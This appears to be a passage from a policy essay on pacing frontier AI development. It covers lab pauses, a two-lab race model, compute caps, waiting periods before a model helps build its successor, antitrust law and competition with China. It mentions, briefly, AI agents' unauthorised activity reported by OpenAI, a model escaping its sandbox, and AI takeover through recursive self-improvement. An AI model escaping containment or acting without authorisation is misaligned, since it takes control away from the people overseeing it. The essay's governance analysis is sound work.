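The closest parallel to the shuttle programme is Anthropic in the spring of 2026, when work was arriving faster than staff could check it. The evidence is unusually good because the company volunteered it. Unlike NASA, which kept flying, Anthropic froze the work for a month and rebuilt the process.

The labs have also put releases in categories with weaker obligations, as NASA did with its foam strikes. Google called a public release "experimental", and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The stakes were far lower than NASA's, and OpenAI's label was accurate, but both companies chose their own labels, which let them launch without a safety report.

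The accounts of GPT-4o and o3 fit the pattern of shortened tests, in which a fixed date limits the time for checking. They are weaker evidence than the shuttle record because investigators could question NASA's managers under oath and read their memos, while most of what outsiders know about these two cases comes from reporters' unnamed sources.

In September 2026, OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, which is an improvement on Challenger, where it fell on the engineers who objected to the launch. But OpenAI also judges whether that burden has been met, so the improvement depends on people who still have products to launch.

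OpenAI and Anthropic treated their 2026 incidents as failures and stopped at least some of the work involved, whereas NASA had come to accept O-ring damage. But these incidents were new and the public was watching, and NASA had also stopped for new problems while it kept flying with familiar ones. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents. At that rate, such incidents could soon become as familiar to its staff as falling foam was to NASA's.

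## Can one lab follow the rule alone, and would a speed limit work better?

A lab that waits until its safeguards are ready gives its competitors time to catch up. OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A careful company's commercial loss can make the world less safe if a more reckless company takes the lead, but it does not necessarily do so.

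### A race between two labs

Suppose two labs, Careful and Hasty, are both close to training a model that could cause a catastrophe, and only the first lab to train one matters, perhaps because its model then does most of the research that follows. The chance of catastrophe is 4% if Careful rushes and finishes first, 1% if Careful spends six months on safeguards and still finishes first, and 10% if Hasty finishes first.

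| Situation | Risk if Careful rushes | Risk if Careful waits six months |
|---|---|---|
| Careful is nine months ahead | 4% | 1% |
| Careful is three months ahead, and Hasty waits too | 4% | 1% |
| Careful is three months ahead, and Hasty carries on | 4% | 10% |

Careful will rarely know which row it is in. If $q$ is the chance that it still gets there first after waiting, then waiting lowers the risk when

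$$q \times 1 + (1-q) \times 10 < 4, \quad\text{or}\quad q > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

So Careful should wait only if it is fairly confident of staying ahead. It needs much less confidence if Hasty is less reckless. If Hasty's risk is 5%, Careful needs only a one in four chance of staying ahead. If Hasty is no riskier than Careful would be in a hurry, waiting helps as long as Careful has any chance of keeping its lead. The safety argument for racing therefore depends on a lab's belief that it is much more careful than its rivals, and most labs will find that easy to believe.

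Many hazards also don't work like a race. A model that escapes its sandbox can do damage whether it was the first of its kind or the third. If each lab's model carries its own independent risk, the total risk when Careful rushes is

$$1 - 0.96 \times 0.90 = 13.6\%$$

and when Careful waits, it is

$$1 - 0.99 \times 0.90 = 10.9\%$$

whatever Hasty does. For hazards like these, competition gives Careful a commercial reason to hurry but not much of a safety reason. The main exception is if the world needs Careful's model to defend itself against Hasty's.

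### The race to the top

Amodei's strategy is to make Hasty more careful. In the November essay, he calls this a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and uses market forces to spread them. When new recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

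There is some evidence for this. Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators almost immediately, although OpenAI's version gives the evaluators less access. Amodei admits there is a tension in the strategy, because a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field by being ahead.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even the best current practices woefully inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still get others to improve.

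In the two-lab example, if the race to the top succeeds, Hasty's risk falls and Careful has less need to stay ahead. A company that believes other labs are following its example should therefore become more willing to stop alone.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a plan for a leading lab to pause alone without giving up its position for good. The lab would halt its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too, and move the staff to alignment and products. It would resume training if the other labs didn't follow. The lab can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with competitors.

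Irving was responding to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had argued against stopping unilaterally to raise awareness. Irving also disputes that companies would find it easier to agree on conditional pauses, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about one another. A pause like Irving's would reduce the lab's lead, but it would show whether rivals will follow, which nobody can learn from statements alone.

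### What each design has to verify

Rules that apply to every lab would reduce the competitive problem. People have proposed three main designs.

| Design | What it restricts | What an auditor must check | How it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-based gate | Any step for which the lab has not shown adequate safeguards | Whether the safety argument is good enough | Auditors accept a weak argument under pressure |
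| Compute cap | The share of computing that goes to improving capabilities | What every large job was for | The lab mislabels jobs or uses computers elsewhere |
| Waiting period | Use of a new model to improve later ones | When the lab finished the model, and what work it has done since | Research continues with a slightly older model |

The strict rule is a safety-based gate. The other two are speed limits, which apply even to a lab with excellent safeguards.

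### The case against relying on safety cases

Westover objects to the version of the rule in which a company must halt development unless it convinces outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy. He argues that this check would come too late and would ignore theft. Nobody yet knows how to make the required safety argument, he says, so auditors would have to make unprincipled judgements while companies pressed them to approve. He thinks the likely result is that dangerous work would continue with the auditors' approval.

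He also raises some less obvious problems. A promise to stop later is hard to believe, but a company that slows down now, to its own disadvantage, gives rivals and foreign governments a reason to trust it. A gate on deployment might also discourage companies from releasing models or giving them revealing tests, so the public would know less about what the best models can do. Without a common standard for safety cases, auditors could favour one company over another for reasons unrelated to safety.

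Westover would rather start with blunt limits. His suggestions include banning the use of models less than six months old for AI research, and cutting the computing used for that research to 10% of its end-of-2026 level, or to zero. Meanwhile, companies would improve their security and researchers would develop a real science of risk assessment.

The best answer to Westover begins by applying the gate to training and internal use, and by treating theft as a hazard. Such a gate would stop a lab with poor security before it had a dangerous model that could be stolen. Amodei's proposed risk assessments cover both training and internal use, and they include security. They would do less about the theft of research ideas, which can happen at any time.

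The objection about evidence is harder to answer. In principle, if nobody can show that a dangerous model is safe, the lab should not go ahead. Westover predicts that it will anyway, and the shuttle programme's record of waivers supports him. However, companies would also press for exceptions to a compute cap. A cap is easier to check, but it doesn't measure danger, so a lab could stay within it while running a model that it doesn't know how to contain.

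For that reason, a speed limit can't replace a gate. Lifland, who works with Westover, prefers compute caps to gates but still thinks governments should be able to block training and deployment. He expects many huge problems with that power but considers it better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

### Capping the computing used for research

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's computing that goes to capability research. In their example, a company initially uses 64% of its computing for that research and 19% to serve customers. After the change, it uses 19% for capability research and 51% to serve customers, with more for misuse filters and other research.

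The company would record every job on its chips, noting who or what started it, what data it used and how long it ran. AI systems and staff would then sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group, and an outside auditor would check them.

The weak point is deciding which jobs count as capability research. Larsen and Dean admit that they can't define it crisply, and plenty of safety research also helps a lab build better models. They count any job that improves capabilities, which closes one loophole but penalises some useful safety work. Executives could also lie, or the company could run experiments on computers outside the audit.

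On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing, a lab that reports using 15% for capability research could be using 21%, two-fifths more than it reports.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI research rapidly speeds itself up, by a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would have to use the year to agree on something more durable.

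A compute cap may also slow the search for better methods less than expected. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute used to develop 36 pretraining improvements found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and doubted that compute caps alone would be enough. However, the requirements of the more compute-intensive innovations were doubling every year, so a fixed cap would affect more of them over time.

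It also matters where the freed computing goes. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving computing from customers to safety research early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the risk assumed at full speed. This shift doesn't delay any capability, and the best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

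Gan's percentages come from assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, and the model limits how long capabilities can be delayed, so it is of little use for judging a long slowdown. But it does suggest a problem with Larsen and Dean's example, in which about 32 of the 45 percentage points taken from capability research go to customers. A regulator might get more safety by requiring the lab to put more of those 45 points into safety research.

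### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

A waiting period is a fixed time after training during which a lab may not use a new model to improve later ones. It targets recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Amodei wants every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days at first, and he wants a qualified agency to be able to extend the period substantially.

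A post by annawang (2026), *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how this might work. The lab would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies one exact version of the model. Until the waiting period ended, the lab could use that version only for safety testing, though it could keep training the model. The wait would start at 10 days and might eventually rise to 90, because some faults take longer to appear in more capable models.

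The auditor could release a named version early in an emergency, for instance if the lab needed a repaired model to counter a harmful one. The proposal lets training continue during the wait because blocking it would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. Better methods would also accumulate and then take effect all at once.

The fingerprint proves which model the lab submitted and when, but it can't show that nobody is using the model. To check that, the auditor would need records like those for a compute cap. A lab could also claim that a new model doesn't need a waiting period because it is not much more capable than the last one. The proposal would penalise a lab that turned out to be wrong, but it doesn't specify the penalty.

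Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The wait applies to each new model that advances the frontier, but only to research on making future models more capable. Amodei, quoted by Reece (2026) in *Today's AI safety posts*, says even a wait this short prevents the tightest loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next one. The wait also gives human researchers more time to study the model. Reece thinks it could be effective against that loop.

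Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer almost too inadequate for words. If six more generations of Claude were enough for AI to escape human control, the waits would add

$$6 \times 14 = 84$$

days, or less than three months. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's position to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 km/h in fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and now thinks 85 km/h would have been fairer. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, unconditionally.

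Häggström's 84 days is generous to Anthropic, because it assumes that research stops completely during each wait. In practice, staff continue with the previous model. If the new one would let them work 1.2 times as fast, each wait costs only

$$14 \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{1.2}\right) \approx 2.3$$

days. Six such waits would cost 14 days in total.

### How much time the limits would buy

The AI Futures Project has estimated the delays with its own model of AI progress. Lifland reports these medians:

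| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days of waiting | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days of waiting | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland assumed that the longer wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. The 14-day estimate assumes that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. Each figure is the middle of a wide range of outcomes.

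Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay does even less, postponing dangerous capabilities by two to three days in the model, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so the postponed run can presumably start with better methods. The delay may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix its security, a benefit the model does not measure.

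Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's latest model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They conclude that neither wait would provide the extra year or two that Amodei has argued could greatly reduce the danger. A 60-day wait gives about 2.1 days of delay per day of waiting. If longer waits worked equally well, which they may not, a year's delay would require a wait of about 174 days, close to the six months that Westover suggests.

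All of these estimates come from one family of models that is sensitive to its assumptions. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant in which AI improves more slowly at judging whether research results will hold up in real use. This change moved the forecast for AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029, a 20-month shift that is far longer than the delay from any proposed wait. The estimates are more useful for comparing policies than for planning around a date, and even the comparisons could change if the model's estimate of how much AI speeds up research is wrong.

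In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo rate caps as about as good as waits, or slightly better, overall. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately, while a wait has longer-lasting structural benefits. They think the difference is small enough that if one is much more feasible, advocates should push for that one.

### Shared limits and antitrust law

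Altman and Brockman propose limiting how capable AI becomes, rather than how quickly it advances, as a waiting period would. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limit could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

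A speed limit would cover a danger that the other designs miss, since a lab could observe every waiting period and still build something nobody understands. But as Constantin points out, the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that exceeded it. It is also unclear what counts as growth in human abilities. If people count as more capable whenever they have better AI tools, each new model could help justify building the next one.

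Labs that agreed on a common capability limit, or even a common waiting period, could also face antitrust lawsuits. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a good motive is not normally a defence.

A government could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, but exemptions can outlast their purpose, and companies could use talks about safety to protect their profits. A lab that adopts a waiting period by itself runs less legal risk than one that negotiates a common limit with its competitors, and a law imposing the limit would make a private agreement unnecessary. Labs therefore have a practical reason to act alone first and ask governments to apply the rule to every lab.

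### Whether China would take the lead

American rules don't bind Chinese developers, and Amodei gives the need to stop authoritarian states from building powerful AI first as one reason to reject a pause. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States can nevertheless afford to slow down, because its main advantage is computing power. It has about nine times as much as China for AI, compared with a research lead of only a few months, which theft could wipe out overnight. If China put half its computing into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have

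$$\frac{9 - 0.5}{0.5} = 17$$

times as much left for everything else.

A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing of a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. That is roughly the square root of 3.5, because adding more experiments brings diminishing returns. By the same rule, cutting capability research from 64% of a lab's computing to 15% would leave it at

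$$\sqrt{\frac{15}{64}} \approx 0.48$$

of its former speed. Since $1.9 \times 0.48 \approx 0.91$, Larsen and Dean's cap would leave the American lab doing research slightly more slowly than the Chinese one, if the Chinese lab divided its computing as the American one did before the cap. The American lead would then shrink gradually, whereas a cap of about 18% would keep the two level. Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its computing or US export controls failed, and either would make the lead shrink faster.

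Slowing American labs would also slow Chinese ones, which, as Lifland and colleagues point out, would have less capable American models to learn from and less valuable research to steal. A short slowdown would therefore reduce the American lead by less than it would if Chinese progress continued at the same pace. But Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than that lead, and so would probably require a deal with China. Amodei welcomes the steps the White House has taken towards a hotline with China for AI incidents, though a hotline would not limit either country's training runs.

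### Who should set the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that AI companies should not make this decision at all. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but clearly puts commercial ambition ahead of his concern, since Anthropic was winning the race and still preparing to sell shares. Karpf also thinks Amodei has consistently favoured regulation that would give Anthropic an advantage.

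He expects embedded evaluators to fail without the force of government behind them. Evaluators who earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company, he says, and if they earn as much, the money will probably come from the same investors. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

Karpf was writing in September. In November, Amodei proposed letting government block training and releases, which partly answers the objection. But Anthropic still wants a large part in designing the rules, and it sets its own pace until a law passes. Voluntary waits are still useful as trials, but a company can end one as soon as it becomes expensive.

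Some critics want AI development to stop altogether. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that stopping too much would do minuscule harm compared with stopping too little. The usual harm from a badly designed rule is unintended delay, and society is unlikely to forget about a technology that valuable. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate with China. If the talks failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

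Leicht considers it a blunder to stop and later resume in a worse position, which is the bottom row of the two-lab table. Grace is right that a delay is much easier to recover from than a catastrophe, but that supports a stop only if others stop too, or if the company that stops keeps its lead. Lifland's and Irving's plans account for this by allowing work to resume if nobody else stops. An unconditional stop by one company, as Häggström wants, makes most sense if its rivals are no more dangerous than it is.
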